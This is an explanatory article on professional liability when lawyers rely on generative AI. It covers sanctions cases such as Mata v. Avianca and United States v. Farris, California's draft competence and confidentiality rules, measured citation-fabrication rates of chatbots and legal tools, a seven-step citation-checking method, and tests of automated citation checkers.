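# Professional liability and duty of care when lawyers rely on AI output

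## Who answers for a lawyer's work

Lawyers use generative AI tools, which produce text from a prompt, to look up law, summarise documents and draft court filings. These tools include general chatbots such as ChatGPT and products sold for legal research. According to the 2026 Legal Industry Report, cited in Insurance Business' *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, 69% of legal professionals use such tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. The tools sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false content presented as fact, such as a court decision that no court made. The rules on professional liability, most of which are older than these tools, determine who pays or who loses a licence when a lawyer relies on a hallucination.

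The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit against an airline. Judge P. Kevin Castel gave an almost day-by-day account of what the lawyers did. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss his suit because he had brought it after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers argued that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

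Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). The answer supported that argument but cited no cases, so he typed "show me specific holdings" and then "show me more cases". ChatGPT supplied them, and Schwartz quoted from its excerpts without having the full text of any of the cases. He looked for the full version of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* but could not find it. Castel could not tell whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one, and thought it damning either way.

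Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, signed the filing on 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but had not looked at any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz unread. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the decisions. LoDuca got extra time by falsely saying that he was on holiday, when it was Schwartz who was away. He then swore an affidavit written by Schwartz, with ChatGPT's excerpts attached. In it he admitted that one of the cases could not be found, but gave no explanation. In May Castel issued a show-cause order, which requires the recipient to explain why they should not be penalized. Schwartz admitted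 where the cases had come from only after that order.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm, payable to the court. He also made them write to Mata and to each real judge named on an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. Much of his reasoning concerned the weeks in which the lawyers stood by the cases, and he wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April. On the same day he dismissed Mata's suit because the treaty's deadline does not pause for a bankruptcy, contrary to the argument that ChatGPT's six invented decisions had been cited to support.

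### Why a false citation convinces

Courts in the United States and England decide cases partly by following earlier ones. A higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts beneath it, and rulings from elsewhere can be persuasive. A lawyer who claims that bankruptcy pauses a treaty deadline therefore needs to cite a court that has held this. The citation identifies the case and where it is published. "925 F.3d 1339", the citation for *Varghese*, refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, where a judge would look for the decision.

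A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by adding one likely piece of text after another. Citations follow a rigid pattern (two names, a volume, an abbreviation, a page, a court, a year), so a model can produce a plausible citation to a case that doesn't exist. A prompt such as "show me more cases" makes a list of cases the likely continuation, whether or not any exist. Some AI tools search a database before they answer, which helps, but they can still misreport what they retrieve. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026), citing an explanation by OpenAI, attributes the fabrications to how developers train and structure the models, and sees no end to the problem.

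The fake *Varghese* opinion named three real appeals judges and discussed the right statute, but its docket number and Federal Reporter page belonged to other cases. The text was a poor imitation of a real opinion, since a wrongful death claim turned without warning into a complaint about an overbooked flight, and Judge Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". He attached the text to his own opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then both added the text and linked its citations. They removed it within days.

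A citation to a case that does not exist is a fabricated citation. The fake opinion also contained subtler errors about real cases. It included a false quotation, attributing to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* words that do not appear in that Supreme Court decision. It also cited *In re Rimstat* for a point about bankruptcy, although the case concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct. This is a misrepresented authority, a real source cited for something it does not say. According to Elrod, the problem now often takes these two forms. They are harder to catch because a reader who only looks up the case will find it. Lawyers therefore have to compare each citation, quotation and legal claim with the original source.

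### What a signature certifies

In the US federal courts, the duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing or filing a paper, a lawyer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. Being wrong does not in itself breach the rule, and lawyers may make arguments that are unlikely to succeed. But as Castel put it, an invented opinion is not existing law, and it gives no ground for changing the law. A lawyer who keeps relying on a filed paper after learning that it has no merit can also breach the rule.

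Honestly believing that a court filing is accurate does not excuse signing it without checking. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a publisher had accused a rival of copying its trade directory, citing ten listings in which it said it had planted false details as traps. A judge's clerk spent one hour telephoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained nothing false. The publisher had mixed up its own records in good faith. The Court, applying an earlier wording of Rule 11, still held it to an objective standard, under which anyone who signs must first make a reasonable inquiry. Citing cases invented by AI is closely comparable, since looking up a citation takes minutes.

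A lawyer who signs a court filing cannot delegate the duty to check it. Justice Scalia (1989), in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, wrote that a lawyer may not leave this to "some trusted subordinate" or a partner, because the signature represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment". LoDuca had done what that passage forbids. The 1989 decision also protected law firms from paying for the signer's breach, but Rule 11 now makes a firm share responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional. Software cannot take the signer's place either. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, another case about material ChatGPT invented, the court called being human "a tacit prerequisite" for complying with the rule, as quoted in National Law Review's *Imagining Lawyer Malpractice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

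The standard for sanctioning a lawyer, meaning penalizing conduct in the case, depends partly on who raises the breach. If the opposing side seeks the sanction, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. After that, the court need only find that the conduct was unreasonable. If the judge acts alone, the lawyer gets no grace period, but the federal appeals court for New York requires a finding of bad faith. The penalty in *Mata* therefore required more than sloppy research. Castel found bad faith in Schwartz's silence about his failed search for *Varghese* and in LoDuca's signing without any inquiry.

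However, LoDuca signed twice, once under penalty of perjury and once under oath, without reading any of the cases. This is a reason to doubt any rule that relies on people certifying that they checked something, since they may certify it without checking.

### Four kinds of consequence

Besides Rule 11, US lawyers must follow their state's rules of professional conduct. The duty of competence requires the knowledge and skill the work needs, including knowledge of the tools. The duty of candour requires lawyers not to mislead a court and to correct false statements made to it; New York's rule covers false statements of both law and fact. Under the duty of supervision, partners and managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that the people working under them follow the same rules. Separately, lawyers owe their clients a duty of care under the ordinary law of negligence, which requires the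 care and skill of a reasonably competent lawyer.

A breach can bring four kinds of consequence, and they have different gatekeepers.

| Consequence | Who starts it | What they must show | Who receives money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court sanction | The judge or the opposing side | Breach of a court rule such as Rule 11, or bad faith | The court, or the opponent for its legal costs |
| Professional discipline | A regulator or bar association, often after a complaint | Breach of the rules of professional conduct | Usually nobody; the lawyer's right to practise is at stake |
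| Malpractice claim (professional negligence in England) | The client | A duty of care, careless work, and a loss that the carelessness caused | The client |
| Loss of insurance cover or employment | The insurer or the firm | For an insurer, that the policy does not cover the conduct; for a firm, whatever its agreement with the lawyer requires | Nobody; the lawyer loses income or protection |

Arleesha Wilson, an Ohio lawyer, faced the first three. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four non-existent cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland. When the federal court told her to produce them or explain why she could not, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases, some with slightly different names, before admitting that she had drafted the brief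 with AI. The court imposed a $7,500 penalty. The local bar association brought her conduct in five client matters before the state's disciplinary board, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely. Separately, two former clients won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had paid none of the court-ordered penalties.

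Sanction money went to the court in *Mata* and in Cleveland, but it can also go to the opposing party. Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026) reports that a firm suing another law firm for malpractice must pay that opponent over made-up quotations. A sanctions hearing also does not always lead to discipline. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, a New York case discussed in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the court found troubling ethical lapses but concluded that they did not warrant a disciplinary investigation.

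When a client sues for malpractice, professional liability insurance normally pays the legal fees, settlements and damages, as Insurance Insider explains. If the insurer refuses, the lawyer has to find the money, and a client who wins may collect little. According to the Utah State Bar's *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, an insurer could argue that a lawyer who blindly relied on a tool provided no professional service, so the policy has nothing to cover. LGWM Law knows of no reported appellate decision on whether these policies cover losses from hallucinations. A lawyer can also lose a job long before a coverage dispute is resolved. The firm Goldberg Segalla cut ties with a partner after admitting that it had filed a motion citing a non-existent case from ChatGPT, according to an Above the Law article reposted in beSpacific's *Biglaw AI Apocalypse Brews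 As One Fake Case Turns Into Litany* (2025).

A lawyer can be sanctioned even when the client has no malpractice claim, because a sanction concerns what the lawyer told the court and a malpractice claim concerns what the client lost. In *Fletcher*, the appeals court identified 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief, including a claim that an earlier court had reversed a sanctions award it had in fact affirmed. The side that filed the brief still won the appeal and avoided paying about $33,000 that the lower court had ordered. Six weeks later, the appeals court imposed a $2,500 fine on the lawyer who had signed the brief. Because her side had won, it is hard to see what loss anyone on it could have sued her for.

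If one of those false quotations had instead gone into a private letter of advice, and the client had relied on it to turn down a good settlement and then lost at trial, Rule 11 would not apply, because nobody presented the letter to a court. The client could still try to recover the loss from the lawyer, but would have to prove that the bad advice caused it. Mata would have struggled to prove that the invented cases caused his loss, because his suit was out of time whatever his lawyers cited.

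## Choosing an AI tool: the duty of competence and the tools' error rates

Steven Schwartz's first mistake in *Mata* was to take ChatGPT for a kind of search engine. The duty of competence covers mistakes like this one. Under comment 8 to the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1, a template that most states follow, lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". A comment to California's competence rule uses the same words.

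Those words leave open how well a lawyer must understand a particular tool and how much of its output to check. Most states that have addressed AI have done so in ethics opinions, according to LawSites (2026), a blog on legal technology. Such opinions can persuade a disciplinary body but do not always bind one. Some lawyers and courts want firmer guidance. In 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court took feedback on adding AI to the comments on its competence rule, according to the state's lawyer regulator, OARC (2025). A New York City Bar Association committee wants a national AI framework in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. California has published some of the most detailed drafts.

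### What to learn before using a tool

The State Bar of California replaced its 2023 guidance on AI in May 2026. The new text, which Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) submitted to the State Bar's board in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, divides competence into two duties. Before using an AI tool for legal work, a lawyer must reasonably understand what it can do, where its data come from, where it fails and what it puts at risk. Afterwards, the lawyer must review, verify and correct its output.

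Schwartz failed at both, and the first failure helps explain the second. A lawyer who knew that ChatGPT could make up citations would probably have taken the lack of search results for *Varghese* as a sign that the case did not exist.

The duty to understand a tool continues after the lawyer has chosen it. Vendors update their models, so under the guidance lawyers must reassess a tool periodically, including when they give it a new kind of task.

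The guidance is not binding, though, and the rule behind it is fairly lenient. A California lawyer breaches rule 1.1 only if the failure to act competently is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). One ordinary mistake with a chatbot would not breach the rule, although the same mistake in a court filing could still bring a sanction. Lawyers who lack a skill the work requires may learn it before they have to do the work, consult a competent colleague or refer the matter to someone else.

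### How much checking is enough

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving its AI guidance into the official comments on the conduct rules. The State Bar's ethics committee approved a first draft on 13 March 2026. Its main sentence would have required a lawyer using any technology to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawSites pointed out that the draft had no exception for routine or low-stakes work.

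Taken literally, this is an enormous duty. If a lawyer had an AI tool summarise a 300-page deposition, the record of a witness's sworn answers before trial, the lawyer would have to check the summary against the transcript, and read the whole transcript to be sure that nothing important was missing. The tool was supposed to save that work. The draft also covered technology in general, so lawyers would have had to verify a deadline calculator's output in the same way. A rule this strict gives busy lawyers a reason to sign off on checks they have not made.

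The committee rewrote the sentence after the first round of comments closed on 4 May. Under the second draft, which it approved on 12 June, competence requires "professional judgment over all aspects of that use", including what the lawyer enters and what the tool produces. The committee kept a strict duty to verify that any authority a lawyer cites to a client or another party exists and is cited accurately. For court filings, a new comment on the duty of candour, unchanged since March, would also require lawyers to make sure that no authority is misstated or taken out of context, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

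Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the revised competence requirement as broader. It does cover more, including prompts and uploaded documents, but it is much less demanding about checking anything other than a citation.

Rule 11 does not cover private advice, and the duty to check citations in letters to clients would fill that gap. Under the second draft, checking the cited cases would be part of professional competence, whether or not the client lost money by relying on the letter.

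In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* (COPRAC is the ethics committee), Morris (2026), a Los Angeles lawyer, objects to the words "all aspects". Read literally, they could require a lawyer to reconstruct computations that no lawyer can inspect. If they cover only the final text, they leave out much of what an AI agent does. An agent is a tool that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as choosing sources, revising a draft and sending an email.

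Morris would limit the duty to material aspects and match the checking to the risk. The lawyer would consider how much the task matters, how much freedom and access the tool has, how easily someone can trace its sources, whether the result will leave the firm, and how much harm an error could do.

Lawyers would do different work on the same tasks depending on which of the three wordings applied. None of the texts is in force, and the entries below are interpretations of them.

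| Task | First draft (March 2026) | Second draft (June 2026) | Morris's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the layout of a contract | Review and verify the result independently | Use professional judgement | A quick look, since little depends on it |
| Summarising a deposition for the lawyer's own use | Check the summary against the transcript | Decide how much to check, and be able to justify it | Check more if the summary lacks page references or will shape advice |
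| Citing a case in a letter to a client | Verify it, like any other output | Verify that it exists and that the citation is accurate | Same as the second draft |
| Citing a case in a court filing | Verify its existence, accuracy and context | Same as the first draft | Verify its existence and accuracy |
| Letting an agent research, draft and send an email | Verify the output | Use judgement over inputs, outputs and perhaps every step between | Approve any important message before the agent sends it |

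Careful people already match their checks to the risk, and Morris would keep the strict duty to check citations. The weakness of this approach is that a lawyer has to judge the risk before seeing the error. Peter LoDuca presumably saw little risk in Schwartz's research. A lawyer who misjudges the risk can also give a respectable explanation afterwards. A fixed rule suits citations because looking one up takes minutes and gives a clear answer. Summaries and strategic advice have no equally quick test, so some flexibility there is hard to avoid.

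The State Bar of California is taking public comment again on AI amendments until 12 January 2027, according to its *Public Comment* page. The California Supreme Court would have to adopt any change. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed separate legislation limiting AI in legal practice, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*.

### How often chatbots invent cases

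A lawyer who wants to check an AI tool's output in proportion to the risk needs to know how often the tool is wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each was the default in the free version at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found hallucinations, and the models produced more than 8,000 case citations.

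The researchers checked all of them using Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the volume and page cited. For example, "995 F.2d 348" is a real reference, but it leads to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, not the grand jury case named beside it.

The earlier GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. A GPT-4o model from mid-2024 fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, a newer model from the same company, fabricated 6.57%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). This increase supports the periodic reassessment in California's guidance, since a lawyer who tested ChatGPT in 2024 and did not test it again would have been wrong about its fabrication rate by late 2025.

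Even small rates add up over a whole document. If each citation has the same independent chance *p* of being fabricated, a draft with *n* citations has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of containing at least one fabrication. For ten citations, that chance is about 94% at the GPT-3.5 rate, 12% at the best GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower these figures somewhat. Still, at any of these rates, a lawyer who regularly filed unchecked drafts would eventually cite an invented case.

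Newer models also put more citations into each document and choose less familiar cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had more than 500 citations in other documents. For GPT-4o, the median fell as low as 105. A less famous case may fit the argument better, but Liu and colleagues note that it is harder to verify, and an experienced lawyer is less likely to recognise it.

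The researchers treat their results as a lower bound because they did not count real cases cited for claims those cases do not support. A count of false citations also excludes omissions, and a brief that cites every case correctly can still lose because the tool failed to find another relevant one. Morris gives the example of an accurate answer that omits a decisive record.

### Whether legal research products do better

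Many legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of real legal sources, then gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. This should make wholly invented cases rarer, but the search can return the wrong passages, and the model can still misreport the right ones.

In the 2025 article *Hallucination Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading legal research tools. UNC Law Library reports their finding that such tools hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. So a lawyer who pays for a specialist product still has to check its output.

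Comparing those figures with GPT-5.1's 6.57% does not show that a free chatbot is more reliable than a paid legal product. Liu and colleagues measured only the share of citations that did not match a real case. They did not count misstatements of real cases, which are also hallucinations in the broader sense. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both kinds of tool and score the answers the same way.

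Both studies also tested systems from before 2026, so neither gives an error rate for the latest tools. A firm can run its own small test of a tool by giving it prompts based on past matters, with client details removed, and looking up every citation. If the firm checks 100 citations and finds no fabrications, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number checked. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 citations with no fabrications. Even then, if each draft had ten citations, roughly one draft in ten could contain an invented case, so the test can help a firm choose a tool but can't replace checking each new brief.

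### Price and checking time

Research with a free chatbot may be expensive once checking is included, because the lawyer has to find each cited case somewhere else. CourtListener is free, but Westlaw requires a subscription. A research product that links each citation to the full opinion makes checking faster, which could matter more than a modest difference in error rates, but only if the lawyer checks the citations.

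Conduct rules also affect who pays for AI tools. Under California's guidance, a general subscription is normally part of a firm's overheads, like its library, and the firm cannot bill it to clients separately. The firm can pass on a per-use fee for a particular client's matter if the fee agreement clearly discloses this, but only at cost unless the client gives informed written consent to a markup. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent writing prompts and reviewing output. The New York State Bar Association has told lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

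These billing rules give lawyers paid by the hour one incentive to check, since they can charge for the time. Lawyers on a flat fee have the opposite incentive, because skipping a check saves them unpaid time.

### When entering client data counts as revealing it

A lawyer can often ask an AI tool about the law without revealing anything about a client. Schwartz's first prompt, for example, named nobody. But to have the tool summarise a client's documents, the lawyer has to disclose the facts in them.

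California lawyers may not reveal a client's confidential information without informed consent, apart from a narrow exception for preventing a crime likely to cause death or serious injury. Under the second draft of the proposed amendments, "reveal" would include exposing information to an AI tool if this creates a substantial risk of access, retention or use that is inconsistent with the duty of confidentiality. The risk can come from the tool itself or from its other users, so a lawyer could reveal a secret even if no other person reads it. To judge the risk, lawyers should consider whether the provider keeps the data or trains models on it, how secure the system is, and whether outsiders could get in. A model trained on one user's data may later use it in an answer to another user.

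The first draft of the rule set the threshold at a "material" risk, and the committee raised it to a "substantial" one in June. The State Bar's May guidance still has the lower threshold. Under that guidance, lawyers must not enter confidential information without informed consent into a tool that may present "material risks to confidentiality or security". If California adopts the June wording, a lawyer could comply with the rule and still violate the guidance.

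The 2023 guidance also required lawyers to anonymise client information. The 2026 version dropped that blanket instruction, so more now depends on each product's terms. Mohebbi and Brewer say that a vendor's general marketing assurances are not enough. Lawyers may need to read the terms of use and privacy policy, which they can accept just by using the product, and sometimes consult a security expert.

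For protecting client data, a product whose contract forbids training on that data and limits its retention is better than a consumer chatbot without those restrictions. But a legal brand doesn't guarantee such terms, and a general chatbot under a strict business contract could be safer than a specialist product with vague ones.

Clients can create the same problem by typing their story into a public chatbot before they see a lawyer. Morris notes that federal courts have reached different conclusions on whether such material stays protected from the other side, depending on facts such as whether a lawyer directed the use and whether the system was public. Morris suggests that lawyers warn clients about this risk when they can foresee it.

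### Tasks to keep away from AI agents

An AI agent with standing access to a firm's email and files can expose far more information than a single prompt can, including one client's information in another client's matter. Under California's guidance, lawyers must limit that access. They must not let an agent file documents in court by itself, or send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. Lawyers have to provide more oversight when an agent acts more freely.

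The Florida Bar is considering a stricter advisory opinion, under which AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). This would apply however accurate the agent was. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on agents.

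A flat ban is easier to follow than a sliding scale, and it doesn't depend on an overworked lawyer's estimate of the risk. But it may still be hard to tell what the ban covers, since choosing which cases to cite also takes judgement, and lawyers already use AI tools for that.

### Whether avoiding AI could be incompetent

Lawyers have to keep up with the benefits of technology as well as its risks, but a lawyer can study a tool, reasonably decide against it and still have kept up. One could argue from the same duty that a lawyer falls short by spending ten hours on a search that a tool would finish in one, or by missing a case that it would have found. Neither of California's first two drafts sets that standard.

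A duty to use AI might develop through malpractice claims. The standard of reasonable care can shift as practice changes, and most legal professionals already use generative AI for work. A client whose lawyer missed an important case might argue that a competent lawyer would have used an AI tool to search for it. The client would still have to prove that the tool would have found the case and that the case would have changed the result. The first could be hard to prove because a generative tool may answer the same question differently each time.

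## Checking what the tool produced

A lawyer who improves an AI draft still needs to check it against the sources. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career, worked on an AI draft for six hours and still filed three invented quotations.

### Six hours of editing: *United States v. Farris*

Howe's client, John Farris, had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case. The trial judge applied a sentencing increase for leading others in the crime, and Farris appealed. Howe represented him at public expense. *United States v. Farris* (2026), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, deals only with Howe's briefs and does not decide the appeal.

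A member of Howe's staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to create a first draft. Howe spent six hours adding to that draft, then repeated the process for the reply brief. He later said he was not familiar with the program.

The judges became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were real. One quotation was attributed to the official commentary on the federal Sentencing Guidelines, and the other two to the court's own past decisions. The judges looked for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a mix-up between sources was unlikely.

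The briefs also misstated both decisions. Howe wrote that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony* the court did set an increase aside, but over a counting question that had nothing to do with Farris. Howe's brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

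In February 2026 the court ordered Howe to send a Westlaw or Lexis copy of every authority and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved and how he had checked the citations. He admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft. In April the judges removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and ordered a replacement to file new briefs, which delayed Farris's appeal further. They also sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association, and to the court's chief judge to consider discipline.

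The opinion lists steps that may be relevant when lawyers use AI:

- reviewing and validating what the tool produces
- considering whether to tell clients or get their informed consent
- protecting confidential and privileged information
- adopting firm-wide policies
- billing ethically
- keeping up with local guidelines

Only the first of these would have caught Howe's errors. The court also told lawyers to check that every citation was accurate, but did not say how.

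Howe probably missed the false quotations in his six hours of checking because they read as smoothly as real ones. Searching each source for the quoted words would have exposed all three within minutes, and his office already had Westlaw. Howe had trusted a tool from a familiar publisher, and someone later did the same. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

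### Seven checks, in order

Liu and colleagues defined five types of false citation based on errors that courts had found in real filings. Each of the first five checks below catches one type, and the last two catch other errors. The order matters because reading a case closely wastes time if it is the wrong case.

1. Does the authority exist? Look up the reference in a legal database. This catches a non-existent citation, such as "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a plaintiff without a lawyer cited in a Nevada federal court.

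2. Do the name and the reference lead to the same case? In a suit against Colgate-Palmolive, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Liu and colleagues call this a case name mismatch. Anyone who searched for the number alone would have found a real case and might have stopped there.

3. Is the page right? Lawyers call the page reference within a case a pincite, and a wrong one sends the judge to a passage that doesn't support the point. People made this mistake before ChatGPT too. An old brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision when it should have cited page 68.

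4. Are the quoted words there? Search for them in the opinion itself, because a general web search can mislead. Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer, had to explain his false citations to a court and quoted *Mata v. Avianca* in his answer. The words came from a 2023 article about *Mata*, according to the court's opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) excerpted. A web search would have found them, but they appear nowhere in the decision. Liu and colleagues call this error a verbatim misquote.

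5. Does the source support the claim? Read enough of the case to know what the court decided and whether the passage comes from the majority or a dissenting judge. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about identifying defamatory words, which that case does not discuss. This is content misrepresentation, and Howe's account of *Washington* is a worse example because the court had done the opposite.

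6. Is it still good law, and does it apply here? A later court may have overruled the decision, or a legislature may have changed the statute. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, also warn about law from the wrong jurisdiction. One brief in Liu and colleagues' collection cited *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, a 2004 appeals decision, with a note that the court had later vacated the judgment. Without the note, a real and accurately quoted case would have misled the reader. AI tools can be confidently out of date. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports high-confidence error rates of up to 31.7% where Indian statutes had changed.

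7. Are the facts right? Compare every statement about the client's case with the record, meaning the documents and testimony before the court. A wrong fact can also lead to the wrong rule. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine someone who lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A real rule gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A tool that overlooked the opponent's identity could quote the 30-day rule perfectly and still be wrong. The opposite mistake would be worse, since someone with 30 days who believed they had 60 could lose the right to appeal.

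### A brief with forty citations

Suppose a lawyer files an AI-drafted brief with 40 case citations and checks none of them. At the lowest fabrication rate that Liu and colleagues measured, 1.23%, the chance of at least one fabricated citation is 1 − 0.9877^40, or about 39%. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, it is about 93%. Such a brief would contain an average of about 0.5 fabricated citations at the lower rate and 2.6 at the higher rate.

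These percentages again assume that errors are independent, but they probably cluster. A tool that finds no good authority on an obscure point may invent several cases for it, as ChatGPT did when Schwartz kept asking for more. One of Feldman's briefs, in the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, contained 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association. Clustering leaves the average number of fabrications unchanged but concentrates them in fewer briefs. If they always came in groups of five, at most about 10% of briefs would contain any at the lower rate, and at most about 53% at the higher one. Because fabrications probably cluster, a lawyer who finds one should be more suspicious of the rest of the draft.

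The rates cover only errors that the first two checks would catch, so the three quotations in *Farris* would not count as errors, because the sources exist. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, about 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. The true share could be higher, since a database of known cases leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

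Tools that search real documents before answering also make unsupported claims. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on Canadian case law and found that the retrieved documents did not support 8% to 29% of the claims in the answers. Even at 8%, a memo with 40 claims would contain about three unsupported ones.

### What automated checkers catch

Software can do some of this checking. To test how well it does, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 model-written statements of what a case had decided, which they verified by hand. The AI checkers could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and search inside them, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. The researchers scored the checkers on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts.

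GPT-5 had the highest recall, flagging 84.4% of the real errors. Its precision was only 40.8%, meaning that 40.8% of its flags were real errors. Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), was 55.0%. For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 caught about 84, missed 16 and raised about 120 false alarms.

Claude Code, a commercial AI agent running the model Opus 4.8, had the best F1 score, at 68.8%, but F1 gives no extra weight to missed errors. For every 100 real errors, it missed 37 and raised only about 20 false alarms. A court clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer it for its low number of false alarms. GPT-5's results look better for a lawyer about to sign a brief, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error can reach the judge.

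Both checkers were much better at some types of error than others:

| Type of error | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary use, because about a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error, and a careful lawyer's brief should contain far fewer. A whole brief would also need a much higher step limit. GPT-5 averaged 15 steps on excerpts that typically had two citations, and it reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts.

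#### Paywalls

Some false alarms happen because the checker cannot open the source. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for the citations in their original briefs and could not find about 10% of them, mostly because those citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The test included 132 correct citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a more careful rule and records legal citations missing from CourtListener as unverifiable rather than fabricated.

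Paywalls also help explain the poor results on page numbers, because for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis show the official page numbers. CourtListener doesn't show whether a case is still good law either. Canada has a free public database of judgments from all its courts, and a tribunal there wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

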